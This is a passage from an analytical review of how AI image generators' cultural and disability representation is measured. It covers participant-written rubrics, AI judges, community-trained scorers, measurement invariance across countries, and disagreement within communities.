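Some failures may come from the prompts. Stable Diffusion 3 often generated unrelated food or buildings from the Indian names, so the researchers gave the Stable Diffusion and Flux models longer prompts that DALL-E 3's rewriting step had produced. One published prompt describes a Kasavu saree "neatly folded on a rustic wooden table", although the rubric requires the pleats and drape to be clearly visible. Another includes "intricate carvings" on the snake boat.

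The individual criteria are more useful to a developer than the pass rates or a score such as CLIPScore, because they identify what each model got wrong. GPT Image-1 mostly failed on the mridangam because it added decorative patterns to the body, while the other four models left out the black circle every time. All of GPT Image-1's rejected notetakers had invalid braille.

### How well an AI judge applied the rubrics

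Johnson and colleagues also used GPT-4o as the judge, running it five times on each image and averaging the results. It agreed with the human marker on 78 to 88% of the images, depending on the object. But most of the images were bad, so a judge that rejected every image would also have agreed with the human most of the time.

| Object | Passed by human | Passed by judge | Agreement | Agreement if the judge rejected everything | Good images the judge passed |
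|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guide cane | 40% | 44% | 84% | 60% | 84% |
| Braille notetaker | 8% | 20% | 82% | 92% | 65% |
| Pallanguzhi | 18% | 12% | 78% | 82% | 22% |
| Mridangam | 10% | 21% | 84% | 90% | 76% |
| Kasavu saree | 12% | 21% | 88% | 88% | 87% |
| Snake boat | 0% | 17% | 83% | 100% | none to pass |

The guide cane was the only object for which GPT-4o did better as a judge than a rule that rejects every image. Such a rule is useless because it can't find the good images, but GPT-4o's approval was also unreliable for most objects. The figures imply that the human had rejected about three-quarters of the notetaker images GPT-4o passed and all of the snake boat images it passed.

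The judge did well on obvious features, such as the colour of a cane, but badly on shape and arrangement. It agreed with the human on only 39% of images about whether braille was valid and on 43% about the boat's stern. It also did poorly on materials that are hard to see in a picture, such as the skin of a drumhead (46%). Agreement was above 80% for 44% of the 48 criteria and below 50% for 10% of them. Some of the criteria it handled worst were among those participants cared about most.

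### Why an all-criteria rule compounds errors

Requiring every criterion to be met makes small errors add up. Suppose a judge marks each criterion correctly 90% of the time and its mistakes are independent. A faultless image passes only if the judge gets every criterion right:

| Criteria in the rubric | Chance that a faultless image passes |
|---|---|
| 5 (Kasavu saree) | 0.9⁵ = 59% |
| 7 (guide cane) | 0.9⁷ = 48% |
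| 10 (snake boat) | 0.9¹⁰ = 35% |

GPT-4o's mistakes were not fully independent. When a notetaker image met a criterion, GPT-4o recognised this between 62% and 100% of the time, depending on the criterion. If the mistakes were independent, multiplying the nine rates would give a pass rate of 16% for good notetaker images, but 65% passed. The mistakes may have fallen on the same few images, or good images may have been easier to mark. One criterion that GPT-4o judges badly can still make most good images fail. It recognised shells or seeds as the right playing pieces in only 27% of the pallanguzhi images that had them, and it passed 22% of the good boards.

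The rule has the opposite effect on bad images, because each fault gives the judge another chance to reject them. A judge that misses each fault half the time will pass 50% of images with one fault, but only 12.5% of images with three. This probably explains why GPT-4o rejected most of the boats even though it accepted 58% of the sterns that the human had rejected.

The same judge could therefore become less reliable as image models improve. A picture with one fault is harder to reject than a picture with five, especially if the judge tends to miss that fault. GPT-4o caught only 35% of cases of invalid braille, which was the fault in every notetaker that GPT Image-1 got wrong.

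A better AI judge would help, and current models probably read shapes and braille better than GPT-4o did. Johnson and colleagues also didn't try to improve GPT-4o's instructions. But some of the difficulty comes from the rubrics. A second researcher, who had not worked with the participants, marked the same images and agreed with the first on only 64% of the guide canes, a lower rate than the AI judge's. The two researchers agreed only 58% of the time on whether a saree had "heavy embellishments". The first remembered that participants had accepted a decorated border and objected only to decoration on the body of the saree, but the rubric doesn't include this distinction. A newer AI judge would have the same problem until someone rewrote the criterion.

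### A standard made of photographs

Another group, with some of the same researchers, used photographs instead of written criteria. In *Engaging Communities Meaningfully in Defining Disability Representation for AI Image Generation*, Thieme, Marques and colleagues (2026) worked for three months with three disability organisations: one for people with vision impairments in Kenya, one for people of short stature in Kenya, and one for people with dwarfism in the United States. Each organisation produced a Community Library of about 400 real photographs that show how its members want to be seen.

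The researchers started with photographs because, when they had asked colleagues about such aspirations, the colleagues answered in abstract terms without describing what "independence", for example, would look like. Each organisation's project lead first chose about ten good pictures and explained the choice. The leads then arranged their main themes as a magazine, consulted other members, and collected the photographs. For each photograph, they wrote why it was a good representation and marked the important people and objects. GPT-4o used the photograph and the explanation to write a prompt for a similar image.

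Some of the preferences in the libraries would be hard to reduce to a list of objects. The lead for the Kenyan vision organisation wanted pictures of people with their hands on a braille device, preferably learning alongside sighted classmates. A correct picture of the device on a table would leave out what mattered most to him. Collecting the photographs also changed the standard. He had left out farming because "we assumed visually impaired people didn't farm", then met many blind farmers on visits to the countryside and added it.

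The organisations differed even when they chose the same theme. All three chose work, but the American organisation wanted images to show ordinary jobs, while the Kenyan organisation for people of short stature emphasised professional achievement and leadership. The American lead preferred the term "people with dwarfism", and her Kenyan counterpart preferred "people of short stature". A single standard for dwarfism would have had to ignore these differences.

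A community may prefer a representation that isn't flattering. The American lead described how strangers stare at people with dwarfism and said she would feel "validated" if some AI images still showed this, because people with dwarfism are not yet fully accepted.

### Training a scorer for each community

*Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* uses these libraries to train an AI judge for each organisation. The researchers gave 100 prompts from each library to Imagen 4 Ultra, GPT-Image-1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, which produced about 300 images per organisation. The project lead gave each image a single mark from 1 to 5 on behalf of the members.

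The researchers had considered asking for separate marks, but the leads found it hard to judge representation apart from image quality. They also struggled to compare images with different failings, such as one that made an adult with a disability look like a child and one that left out the disability. A single mark lets the lead decide what matters in each image. According to Thieme and colleagues, the lead of the Kenyan short-stature organisation noticed that the stepping stool in one classroom picture was a type someone could easily fall off, though the picture would have passed a rubric that required only a stool.

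The Community Scorers are versions of Phi-4-Multimodal, a fairly small Microsoft model that processes text and images. The researchers trained each one on about 70% of its organisation's ratings. They used the rest to choose the best version, then tested it on 90 to 120 images made from new prompts, such as "A blind person cooking". The same lead rated these images too. The table shows Kendall's tau between each score and the lead's ratings.

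| Score | What it measures | Vision, Kenya | Short stature, Kenya | Dwarfism, US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | Match with the prompt | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| HPSv2 | General taste | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| VQ2 | Match with the prompt, by question and answer | 0.00 | −0.09 | 0.09 |
| CAIRE | Cultural relevance | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| LLaVAScore | Match with the prompt, as rated by an AI model | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
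| Phi-4 without the ratings | Representation of the community | −0.05 | −0.06 | 0.00 |
| Community Scorer | Representation of the community | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

The Community Scorers did best for all three organisations. But a tau of 0.22 means that, ignoring ties, the scorer ranks only about 61% of image pairs in the same order as the lead, compared with 50% for guessing.

The comparison with untrained Phi-4 is the best evidence for the method. Both versions start from the same model, and the untrained one did no better than chance, so the improvement, which was statistically significant for every organisation, must come from the ratings. A few hundred ratings evidently contain information about a community's preferences that the untrained model lacked or could not use.

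It is less certain that the method beats existing tools. LLaVAScore, the strongest of them overall, needs no community ratings, and the Community Scorers beat it by 0.07, 0.15 and 0.16, with p-values of 0.19, 0.08 and 0.03. Because the researchers made three comparisons, they required a p-value below about 0.017, so none of the differences was statistically significant. But the Community Scorers led each time and the test sets were small, so there may well be a real advantage. A larger test could settle this. It should also include a current large model given the community's own descriptions of good images, which would be a tougher comparison than any score in the table.

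A rater's own consistency limits how well any scorer can match their ratings. The lead of the Kenyan vision organisation rated some images again six months later, and the two sets of ratings had a weighted kappa of 0.54, a measure of agreement that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The Community Scorer's weighted kappa with the lead's ratings on the test images was 0.24, so it had considerable room to improve. The lead lowered several ratings the second time after noticing faults such as an implausible guide dog or a misplaced cane. A scorer trained on the first ratings would have learned not to penalise some of these faults.

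### Using the scorers as filters

A company could use a Community Scorer to discard bad images before users see them. The researchers simulated this by keeping only the test images that the scorer rated 4 or 5. They counted an image as good if the lead had rated it 4 or 5, and bad if the lead had rated it 1 or 2.

The untrained model kept 95 to 100% of both good and bad images. The Community Scorers kept 20 to 50% of the bad images, depending on the organisation, and 69 to 90% of the good ones. The reduction in bad images was statistically significant for all three organisations.

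If half of a model's images were good and half bad, a filter at the worse end of both these ranges would raise the share of good images from 50% to 58%, and one at the better end would raise it to 82%. The filter would also discard between a tenth and a third of the good images. That may not matter much to a user who can generate another picture, but a company using the filter to select training data would lose scarce images of people who are already underrepresented.

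The scorers may also miss the worst images. To spare the leads, the researchers screened out most pictures that left out the disability, put a blindfold on a blind person or gave someone with dwarfism pointed ears, so such pictures were rare or absent in the training data. The researchers say nobody should rely on the scorers to detect extreme harms, so a company would need another filter for those.

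Such a filter also checks images one at a time, so it can't detect repetition across a set. The researchers recommend measuring diversity separately. Using demeaning text as an example, Wallach and colleagues warn that suppressing it could also censor text that members of a group want when they write about their own lives. An image filter could likewise remove the pictures of staring strangers that the American lead wanted to keep.

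A Community Scorer is also harder to question than a rubric. Anyone can read a rubric's rule that a guide cane must have white sections and dispute it, as Wallach and colleagues hoped. A scorer returns only a number, so a community member who disagrees with the score can't see which preference the software got wrong. But a scorer can use judgements nobody has managed to put into words, and a community might reasonably want a rubric for objects and a scorer for whole scenes.

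### Would it work for national and ethnic cultures?

Wallach and colleagues argue that researchers must check validity again whenever they use an instrument in a new context. The Community Scorers' results come from three disability organisations, so they are weak evidence about how well a scorer would work for Nigeria or Punjabis. The rubric study included two regional cultures, but its rubrics cover single objects, and many complaints about generated images concern whole scenes. A rubric for a snake boat wouldn't help judge pictures that show Kampala as a village of grass-thatched huts.

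National cultures may also be harder to learn. The organisations in the study had defined memberships, established ways of consulting members, and a limited range of subjects. A library of 400 photographs would have to cover far more for a whole country. The scorer for the Kenyan vision organisation had the lowest tau, and the researchers suggest that this organisation's preferences may be more varied and complex than the others'. If so, a scorer for a country might need many more than 300 ratings.

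In a convincing test, several national or ethnic groups would each build a library and train a scorer. Members who had not helped to set the standard would then rate new images of ordinary scenes, made by image models released after the scorer's training. The scorer should predict their ratings significantly better than the best general score does, and nearly as well as one member's ratings predict another's. The images that Kiden and colleagues collected ratings for would be a useful start, but there are only 39 for each country, compared with the 300 used here.

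The test should also show that each scorer has learned its own community's preferences. A scorer could do well just by recognising deformed hands and unnatural faces, which every community dislikes. Researchers could check for this by swapping scorers between two similar groups, such as Kerala and Tamil Nadu, and seeing whether each group's own scorer predicts its ratings better than the other group's scorer does. They could do this now with the two dwarfism organisations, which used the same 40 test prompts. If the American scorer predicted the Kenyan ratings as well as the Kenyan scorer did, there would be little reason to train one for each community.

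## Can one score mean the same thing in every culture?

Readers compare a benchmark's scores across countries because the scale is the same everywhere, but raters in different countries may use that scale differently. In CUBE, each country had its own raters, and a 3 from an American may not mean the same as a 3 from a Brazilian. The gap between CUBE's scores for American and Brazilian food may therefore not reflect a difference in how well Imagen 2 draws the two cuisines.

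Even if existing scores matched the judgement of the people depicted, a universal test of cultural representation might still be impossible in principle. A score could perfectly match Brazilians' ratings of pictures of Brazil and Americans' ratings of pictures of the United States, but it would be useless for comparing the two countries if the two groups used the rating scale differently.

### The argument against general-purpose benchmarks

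*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) argues that no benchmark can measure a general ability. Its title comes from a Sesame Street picture book in which Grover visits a museum that is supposed to contain everything. The museum has one room for carrots and another for things found on a wall, but the door marked "Everything Else" leads outdoors.

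Raji and colleagues compare this museum to ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a set of English-language tests. Researchers treated high scores on these as progress towards understanding images or language in general. The team argues that the scores can't support such claims, because every dataset is finite, specific and tied to a context. It also objects that developers often build general benchmarks from whatever tasks are easily available, without a theory of the ability they want to measure.

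Critics of broad benchmarks accept them for some tasks. From the 1980s, researchers in speech recognition and machine translation made steady progress by competing on shared tests, which worked because the tasks were narrow and practical. Problems began when others used shared tests to measure abilities with no clear boundary.

The paper's argument applies fairly directly to cultural benchmarks, although it does not discuss them. Kannen and colleagues say that CUBE measures "cultural competence", but it tests only food, landmarks and art. Its scores are good evidence of how well a model depicts famous dishes and buildings, but much weaker evidence of cultural competence.

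A supporter of benchmarks could reply that every test is a sample, and that an examiner can learn something about how a candidate will drive elsewhere from a test on a few streets. This reply works when testers know roughly what they are sampling from. Someone could draw up a reasonable list of Brazilian dishes and pick some at random, but nobody has a comparable list of everything in Brazilian culture, and participants in the workshops run by Kiden and colleagues kept adding to theirs. The lack of such a list is a reason not to give a whole culture a single score, but it isn't an objection to a test of Brazilian dishes. It also doesn't settle whether scores on such a narrow test are comparable between countries.

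### Concepts from inside and outside a culture

Cross-cultural psychologists distinguish emic concepts, which come from within a culture, from etic concepts, which researchers bring from outside and apply to several cultures. The linguist Kenneth Pike coined the words in the 1950s from "phonemic" and "phonetic". A phonetic description records the difference between the sounds of "r" and "l" in any language. A phonemic description covers only the differences that matter to speakers of one language, so it separates the two sounds in English but not in Japanese.

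CUBE's question about how realistic an image looks is etic, because Google's researchers wrote it and put it to raters in eight countries. The rule that a guide cane must not have a curved handle is emic, because it came from blind people discussing pictures of canes. An emic criterion is more likely to capture what matters to the people concerned, but it may have no equivalent elsewhere. For example, a score for the stern of a snake boat can't be compared with a score for the border of a saree.

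An etic question makes comparison possible, but people may interpret it differently. One rater could take "realistic" to mean "looks like a photograph", while another could take it to mean "looks like life here". Some etic questions work better than others. Asking every group whether an image was demeaning revealed the contrast between Uganda and Switzerland, which a count of stereotypes would have hidden. Psychologists have developed a way to check whether an etic question works across groups.

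### Measurement invariance

A test has measurement invariance if its scores mean the same thing in every group that takes it. The usual way to check this starts from a simple model of how people answer a question:

rating = intercept + loading × underlying quality + random error

*Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method* defines the loading as the effect of the underlying quality on the answer, and the intercept as the answer expected from someone with an average level of that quality. These terms come from questionnaires in which people describe themselves. When people rate images, the loading corresponds roughly to how much a group's ratings differ between better and worse pictures, and the intercept to how lenient the group is.

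*Exchange and Communal Orientations (ECO) scale* (2025), which compared Polish and American answers to a questionnaire about relationships, describes three levels of invariance, each of which builds on the one before:

- Configural invariance means that the same questions measure the same underlying qualities in every group. Without it, researchers can't compare the scores at all.
- Metric invariance means that the loadings are also equal. Researchers can then compare how the qualities relate to each other in different groups.
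- Scalar invariance means that the intercepts are equal too. Only then can researchers compare the groups' averages.

In the invented example below, three groups rate the same three images.

| True quality of the image | Group A | Group B, one point stricter | Group C, less sensitive to differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.5 |
| Average | 3 | 2 | 3 |

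Groups A and B have the same loading but different intercepts. They saw the same images and their averages differ by a full point, but each group's marks give the correct distance between a good image and a bad one. Group C has a lower loading. Its average matches Group A's, but its marks show only half the correct distance between any two images. All three groups put the images in the same order, so neither problem changes the ranking within a group.

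Carefully developed questionnaires can fail at the last level, scalar invariance. *An assessment tool for the international healthy eating report card* tested two scales about young children's eating in Australia, Hong Kong, Singapore and the United States. Both had configural and metric invariance but not scalar invariance. *Generative AI Use and Critical Thinking Dispositions in Higher Education* (2026) found the same pattern between Turkish-speaking and English-speaking samples, and its authors advise caution in comparing the averages. These two examples show that asking everyone the same question is not enough to make scores comparable, though they don't show how common the problem is.

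### Realism ratings in Brazil and the United States

CUBE's realism ratings show how this could affect a cultural benchmark. Raters marked each image from 1 (completely artificial) to 5 (like a photograph). Imagen 2's food pictures averaged 4.4 in Brazil and 2.2 in the United States. It would be surprising if the model drew Brazilian food far more realistically, though that is the simplest explanation, because captions in common training datasets mention the United States far more often than South America.

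Alternatively, the American raters may have been stricter. Each average combines the quality of the pictures with the leniency of the raters:

4.4 = quality of the Brazilian pictures + leniency of the Brazilian raters

2.2 = quality of the American pictures + leniency of the American raters

With two equations and four unknowns, many answers fit. The pictures could differ by 2.2 points, with the raters equally strict. Or both sets of pictures could deserve 3.3, with the Brazilians 1.1 points too generous and the Americans 1.1 points too harsh. Nobody measured strictness, so the idea that it contributed is an inference from the study's design. Kannen and colleagues trained the raters and gave them reference examples, which may have reduced differences in strictness, but they still warn that the ratings may be hard to compare between cultures.

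The other realism ratings give some clues.

| | Brazil | USA | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food, Imagen 2 | 4.4 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Food, SDXL | 2.1 | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| Landmarks, Imagen 2 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 0.1 |
| Landmarks, SDXL | 3.5 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Art, Imagen 2 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Art, SDXL | 1.3 | 1.4 | −0.1 |

The American raters look strict about realism. Their six averages have a mean of 1.9, lower than in any other country except Japan. But they gave the highest marks for faithfulness, with a mean of 3.6. They apparently thought the pictures showed the right things but looked fake. A single correction for "American strictness" would not work, because any strictness applied only to realism.

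But strictness is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Brazilian and American raters gave Imagen 2's landmarks almost the same score. The two countries' scores differ by 0.8 points on average, so a constant difference in strictness would explain at most 0.8 of the 2.2-point gap for Imagen 2's food. The rest could be chance, a different standard for food in particular, or a real difference in the pictures. Brazilian raters gave the same food pictures only 1.9 for faithfulness, so Imagen 2 may have produced convincing photographs of the wrong dishes.

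Comparisons within a country are safer. On realistic food, Imagen 2 beat SDXL by 2.3 points in Brazil and by 0.3 in the United States. Each country's raters marked both models, so a constant difference in strictness cancels out. Concluding that Imagen 2's lead was larger in Brazil still requires metric invariance, since one country's raters might spread their marks more widely.

### A design that would separate strictness from quality

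The standard invariance test needs several questions about the same quality, but CUBE includes only one about realism. A simpler solution is to have both groups rate both sets of pictures. In the table below, 4.4 and 2.2 are CUBE's results and the other two figures are invented.

| | Pictures of Brazilian food | Pictures of American food |
|---|---|---|
| Brazilian raters | 4.4 | 3.4 |
| American raters | 3.2 | 2.2 |

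In this example, the Brazilians give every set of pictures 1.2 points more than the Americans do, and both groups give the Brazilian food 1.0 point more than the American food. Slightly more than half of the original gap would come from the raters, and the rest from the pictures. If people were especially hard on food they knew well, the table would show that too, because the differences would not be constant.

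Having everyone rate every image would be expensive with eight countries. Researchers could instead add a small common set to each group's images, perhaps 30 generated and real pictures of things familiar everywhere. If one group rated these a point lower than another, researchers would probably need to raise its other scores by about as much.

The same raters can judge realism in pictures from different countries, since an American can tell whether a Brazilian stew looks like plastic. But they may not know what the stew should contain, so faithfulness needs local raters. To make their scores comparable, each group could also rate unlabeled real photographs from its own country and pictures with a known mistake, mixed in with the generated ones. If Nigerian raters gave real Nigerian dishes 4.8 and Japanese raters gave real Japanese dishes 4.0, an average of 3.5 for generated pictures would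 be a better result in Japan than in Nigeria. This check assumes that the known mistakes are equally serious in both countries, which someone from each culture would have to judge.

Without such checks, it will remain unclear whether low scores come from poor images or strict annotators. In *CulturalFrames*, for example, annotators in Asian countries tended to give lower scores on several criteria, including image quality. The models may have drawn Asian scenes badly, or these annotators may have been stricter. But a general Asian tendency towards strictness would not fit CUBE, where Indian raters gave the highest average marks for realism and Japanese raters the lowest.

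### How closely existing scores match people's ratings

A score can be useful within one country even if it can't be compared across countries. A developer who wants better pictures of Iran needs only a score that ranks those pictures roughly as Iranians would. CulturalFrames tested several scores for this kind of agreement.

The researchers started with statements about customs from Cultural Atlas, an educational resource based on interviews with communities. They used GPT-4o to turn each statement into prompts, so a statement about respect for elders in India became a prompt about grandchildren touching their grandfather's feet. Three people who knew the culture checked each prompt. The prompts cover family, greetings, etiquette, religion and important dates. The researchers then requested one image per prompt from each of two open models, Flux.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, and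 two commercial ones, Imagen 3 and GPT-Image. Imagen 3 refused 290 of the 983 prompts, mainly because of rules against depicting children, so the comparison between models leaves out some family scenes.

At least 25 annotators took part in each country, and three rated each image. The researchers compared these ratings with automatic scores using Spearman's rank correlation, which, like Kendall's tau, is 1 when two rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated. For how well an image matched its prompt, the two highest correlations were 0.31 for UnifiedReward, an AI judge trained on people's preferences, and 0.30 for VIEScore, which uses GPT-4o with written instructions. CLIPScore did consistently poorly. For image quality, UnifiedReward reached only 0.17, and a model trained specifically to judge quality was close to zero.

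Existing scores do correlate poorly with human judgement, as the researchers conclude. But the correlation between annotators was only 0.38 on the same question, so the best scores agreed with people almost as well as people agreed with each other. The gap was wider on the overall rating, where VIEScore's correlation with human ratings was 0.31 and the correlation between annotators was 0.42.

VIEScore also explains its scores, but the explanations were less convincing than the scores. Four language models compared the explanations with the annotators' complaints and rated the match 2.19 out of 5. Giving VIEScore the annotators' guidelines raised the match to 2.37 and the correlation between its scores and their ratings from 0.30 to 0.32. A developer could use VIEScore to choose between two images, but its explanations would often be wrong about what to fix.

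*CuRe* (Rege, Nie and colleagues, 2025) bases its scores on how much information a prompt must include before a model draws something correctly. Given only the word "banku", the name of a Ghanaian dumpling, a model drew a bank. With "Ghana" added, it drew a man, and the picture looked roughly right only when the prompt also mentioned a dumpling. One of the CuRe scores measures how similar the picture for the name alone is to the model's pictures of the general category. Pierogi, the Polish dumplings, scored 0.83 against pictures of dumplings, while banku scored 0.49. The method needs no photographs of the real thing, so it is easy to apply to obscure items.

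The team tested its scores on 300 items from 64 countries. Three people from each country rated, among other things, how likely they would be to find such an image there. The abstract reports "much stronger correlations" with human judgement than earlier scores had. The table shows Spearman's correlation with the likelihood rating for three image models.

| Score | Flux.1-dev | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | Stable Diffusion 1.5 |
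|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 (general taste) | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash as judge | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Similarity to real photographs | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| CuRe, image compared with text | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| CuRe, image compared with the category | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |

These figures don't support "much stronger". The better CuRe score is slightly ahead of HPSv2 for one model, behind it for another and level with it for the third, and every correlation is below 0.3. The claim fits the comparison with two earlier scores based on direct questions about cultural relevance or identity, whose correlations were between 0.05 and 0.19. CuRe's diversity score also beat other measures of variety, including the one from CUBE, whose correlation was close to zero. But there was no strong reason to expect a measure of variety to predict whether one picture looks right.

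Rege and colleagues also point out that many automatic scorers may overrate pictures from image models trained on the same data as the scorer. Stable Diffusion models did especially well when the scorer had been trained on LAION-2B, a dataset also used to train those models. Changing the scorer's training data could therefore change which image model appears to be best.

CultDiff, a 2025 benchmark of architecture, clothing and food, covers ten countries and has 4,500 human annotations, according to CulturalFrames. It includes a similarity measure trained to predict people's judgements of real and generated images. Such a measure suits objects with a recognisable form, but is less suited to a greeting or a family meal, which can look very different from a reference photograph and still be right.

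*Debiasing Text-to-Image Evaluation via Implicit Cultural Alignment Reward Modeling* instead used the CulturalFrames ratings to train a small AI judge. The judge sees two images for the same prompt and learns to give the one people preferred a higher number. The difference between the numbers determines the predicted probability that people prefer the first image:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of first image − score of second image))

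For a priest blessing herbs in a German country church, the judge gave a score of 1.22 to the preferred image and 0.51 to one in which an annotator could see no church. The 0.71 difference corresponds to a probability of 67%.

The judge picked the image people preferred in 83% of pairs, compared with 77% for VQAScore (Lin and colleagues' single-question score), 73% for GPT-4o and 53% for CLIPScore, barely better than guessing. This is the strongest result so far for an automatic score of unstated cultural expectations, but the test conditions were favourable. The researchers removed about 9% of pairs because people had rated the two images almost equally, and the judge had been trained on ratings from the same benchmark, while the scores it beat had not. The judge's lead over VQAScore nearly disappeared when the researchers measured agreement with the ratings using Kendall's tau (0.375 against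 0.363).

An overall accuracy of 83% also doesn't show that the judge works equally well everywhere. A better test would train the judge without one country's ratings, then check whether it could predict them. If it failed for Iran when trained on the other nine countries, each new country would need its own ratings, much as each disability organisation needed its own Community Scorer.

### The same judges in five African communities

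*Toward Cultural Alignment* (Ochieng, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports results separately for each community. Its 19 raters came from five African communities: the Hausa of northern Nigeria, the Kikuyu and Luo of Kenya, the AmaXhosa of South Africa and Xichangana speakers in Mozambique. They marked AI-generated stories from 0 to 100 for how well each fitted their culture. Each story was about daily life with diabetes and had four short paragraphs, each with a picture. Five AI judges, including GPT-5.5, marked the same 199 stories on the same scale.

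The table shows the correlation between the judges' marks and the representatives' average marks. It also shows how much the representatives agreed with each other, measured by the intraclass correlation, which equals 1 when they agree perfectly.

| Community | Lowest and highest correlation among the five judges | Agreement among representatives |
|---|---|---|
| Luo | 0.82 to 0.89 | 0.60 to 0.63 |
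| Hausa | 0.67 to 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Kikuyu | 0.50 to 0.64 | 0.60 to 0.63 |
| Xichangana | 0.39 to 0.51 | 0.33 |
| AmaXhosa | 0.26 to 0.40 | 0.60 to 0.63 |

For the Luo stories, any of the five judges would have been a useful substitute for people, at least for ranking stories. For the AmaXhosa stories, none of the correlations was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Representatives agreed among themselves about equally well in both communities, so disagreement among people doesn't explain the difference, and it is not clear what does. These figures can't be compared directly with those from CulturalFrames, because they use a different type of correlation and the stories came from language models of very different sizes, which probably made good and bad stories easier to tell apart.

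The level of the scores varied as well as the order. Xichangana representatives gave their stories an average of 24.5, while the AI judges' scores were 35 to 45 points higher. For the Kikuyu stories, two of the judges gave scores 14 to 16 points lower than people did. A company that published only stories with at least 60 points from an AI judge would have accepted many Xichangana stories that the representatives considered poor, and might have rejected Kikuyu stories that people liked.

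A constant error is easy to correct. If a judge is always 40 points too generous, a developer can subtract 40, and the 40 or so rated stories from each community would be enough to estimate the error roughly. But subtraction doesn't change the order in which a judge ranks the stories, so it can't help where the correlation is weak. The Xichangana correlations may also understate the judges' ability, because the representatives gave nearly all the stories similar low marks, with a standard deviation of only 4.5 points, which left little difference for a judge to detect.

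The problem from CUBE also arises here, because the Xichangana representatives may simply have been stricter than the others. Ochieng and colleagues warn against comparing the communities' averages directly. But the representatives explained their marks in group discussions. The Xichangana stories were in Portuguese, and one participant noticed a grammatical habit typical of Brazil. Another objected to a patient wearing a hat during a hospital consultation, which people there consider disrespectful. Others can check these specific mistakes, so at least part of the low score reflects problems in the stories. The explanations can't prove that two groups use a scale in the same way, but they are much better evidence than the scores alone.

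### What the scores catch and what they miss

Automatic scores are more reliable for checking whether an image shows a named object than for checking whether it looks as if it comes from a particular country. Rege and colleagues also asked people whether a picture showed the item and how similar it was to real photographs. For Flux.1-dev, the better CuRe score had a correlation of 0.38 with people's answers about the item and 0.42 with those about similarity, compared with 0.27 for their answers about whether such an image might be found in the country. Gemini's marks followed the same pattern, with correlations of 0.41 for the item and 0.23 for the country.

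General appeal is also a poor guide to cultural representation. Based on ratings from a public contest where people choose between pairs of images, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large would beat the much older Stable Diffusion 1.5 about 93% of the time. But when people rated how likely the two models' images were in their own country, the newer model scored only slightly higher, averaging 2.99 out of 5 compared with 2.72.

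Prompt-based scores such as TIFA can detect problems with details stated in the prompt, but not with unstated expectations. UCOGC, a 2024 benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, has 67,620 human annotations from tests covering 30 countries, but CulturalFrames classes it with CUBE and CultDiff as measuring only what the prompt states. In CulturalFrames, 44% of ratings found a mismatch with the prompt. Stated details were at fault in 68% of those ratings (about 30% of all ratings) and unstated ones in 49% (about 22% of all ratings), with some overlap.

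The balance also varies by country. Around two-thirds of comments from Canada, Poland, Germany and Brazil concerned stated details, but only about a third did in Japan and Iran. A prompt-based score will therefore miss more of what people complain about in Japan than in Canada. This variation is also a reason to doubt configural invariance, since a mark of 0.5 for "alignment" may mainly reflect a missing object in one country and an inappropriate setting in another. However, the ratings can't rule out that the models simply make different mistakes for different countries.

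A story can include the right cultural objects and still use them in the wrong context. The African representatives marked the parts of each story that affected their judgement, and rejected 26% of the image details they marked, compared with 14% of the text. Some stories were generic apart from a correct name or object, such as a Kikuyu name that felt "thrown in". Others contained nothing wrong, but an AmaXhosa participant thought that anyone from any culture could have told them. If a score counted cultural objects, the first kind of story would gain points, while the second might lose points only for its lack of objects, which adding more names would appear to fix.

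Overall ratings are also a weak guide to stereotypes. Annotators in CulturalFrames flagged between 10% and 16% of each model's images as stereotypical, but these flags correlated only weakly with the overall rating (−0.21), while the match with the prompt correlated strongly (0.68). An automatic score that predicted the overall rating perfectly could therefore still miss many stereotypes. The true rate of stereotyping may also be higher, since the researchers generated only one image per prompt, which they acknowledge hides patterns of repetition.

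Scores can also miss gradual damage. *Exposing Blindspots*, the study that found a modern, US-like default, also tested models that edit existing pictures. Repeated editing eroded the pictures' cultural fidelity while standard metrics stayed flat. If a picture keeps the object named in the prompt but its clothing and buildings become more generic, a score based on the prompt would probably change little.

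Content that looks ordinary to outsiders but is offensive in one place is the hardest for a general-purpose judge to assess. For *CuRSE-Bench*, Jang, Son and colleagues (2026) collected 10,709 descriptions of such scenes from six regions. They had the same AI model rate harmfulness from 0 to 10 with and without background knowledge about the relevant region. Its average rating was 7.74 with that knowledge and 6.92 without it. For content that is harmful anywhere, the two averages differed by only 0.02, so the knowledge did not simply make the judge harsher on everything.

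All the judges in this comparison were models, although native speakers had confirmed that each description was harmful in its region. The researchers chose scenes whose problem outsiders would not recognise, so the gap of 0.82 is not an estimate for everyday images. They conclude that this kind of harm depends on both the image and the culture. A picture shown in six regions may therefore need six scores, even if one model produces them all.

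## Whose judgement counts when members of a community disagree?

Members of a region or community often disagree about what its score should be, but giving each group its own score assumes that they would mostly agree. In the study by Kiden and colleagues, the Swiss, Nigerian and Korean groups had only three evaluators each, and in every group at least one evaluator rejected an image that another accepted.

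A serious objection to community assessment is that nobody can consult all of a community's factions, minorities and emigrants. Researchers tend to reach people who speak English, live in cities, belong to organisations and have time for a workshop, so a "community standard" may record the views of the best-connected members. Attaching the community's name to those views also makes them harder to challenge. Someone offended by an image that a company's staff approved can answer that the staff don't know the culture, but a member who objects to an image approved by "the community" seems to be contradicting their own people. Software then applies the same view to every new image. On this argument, community assessment only moves the power to define a culture from the company to whichever members the researchers happened to meet.

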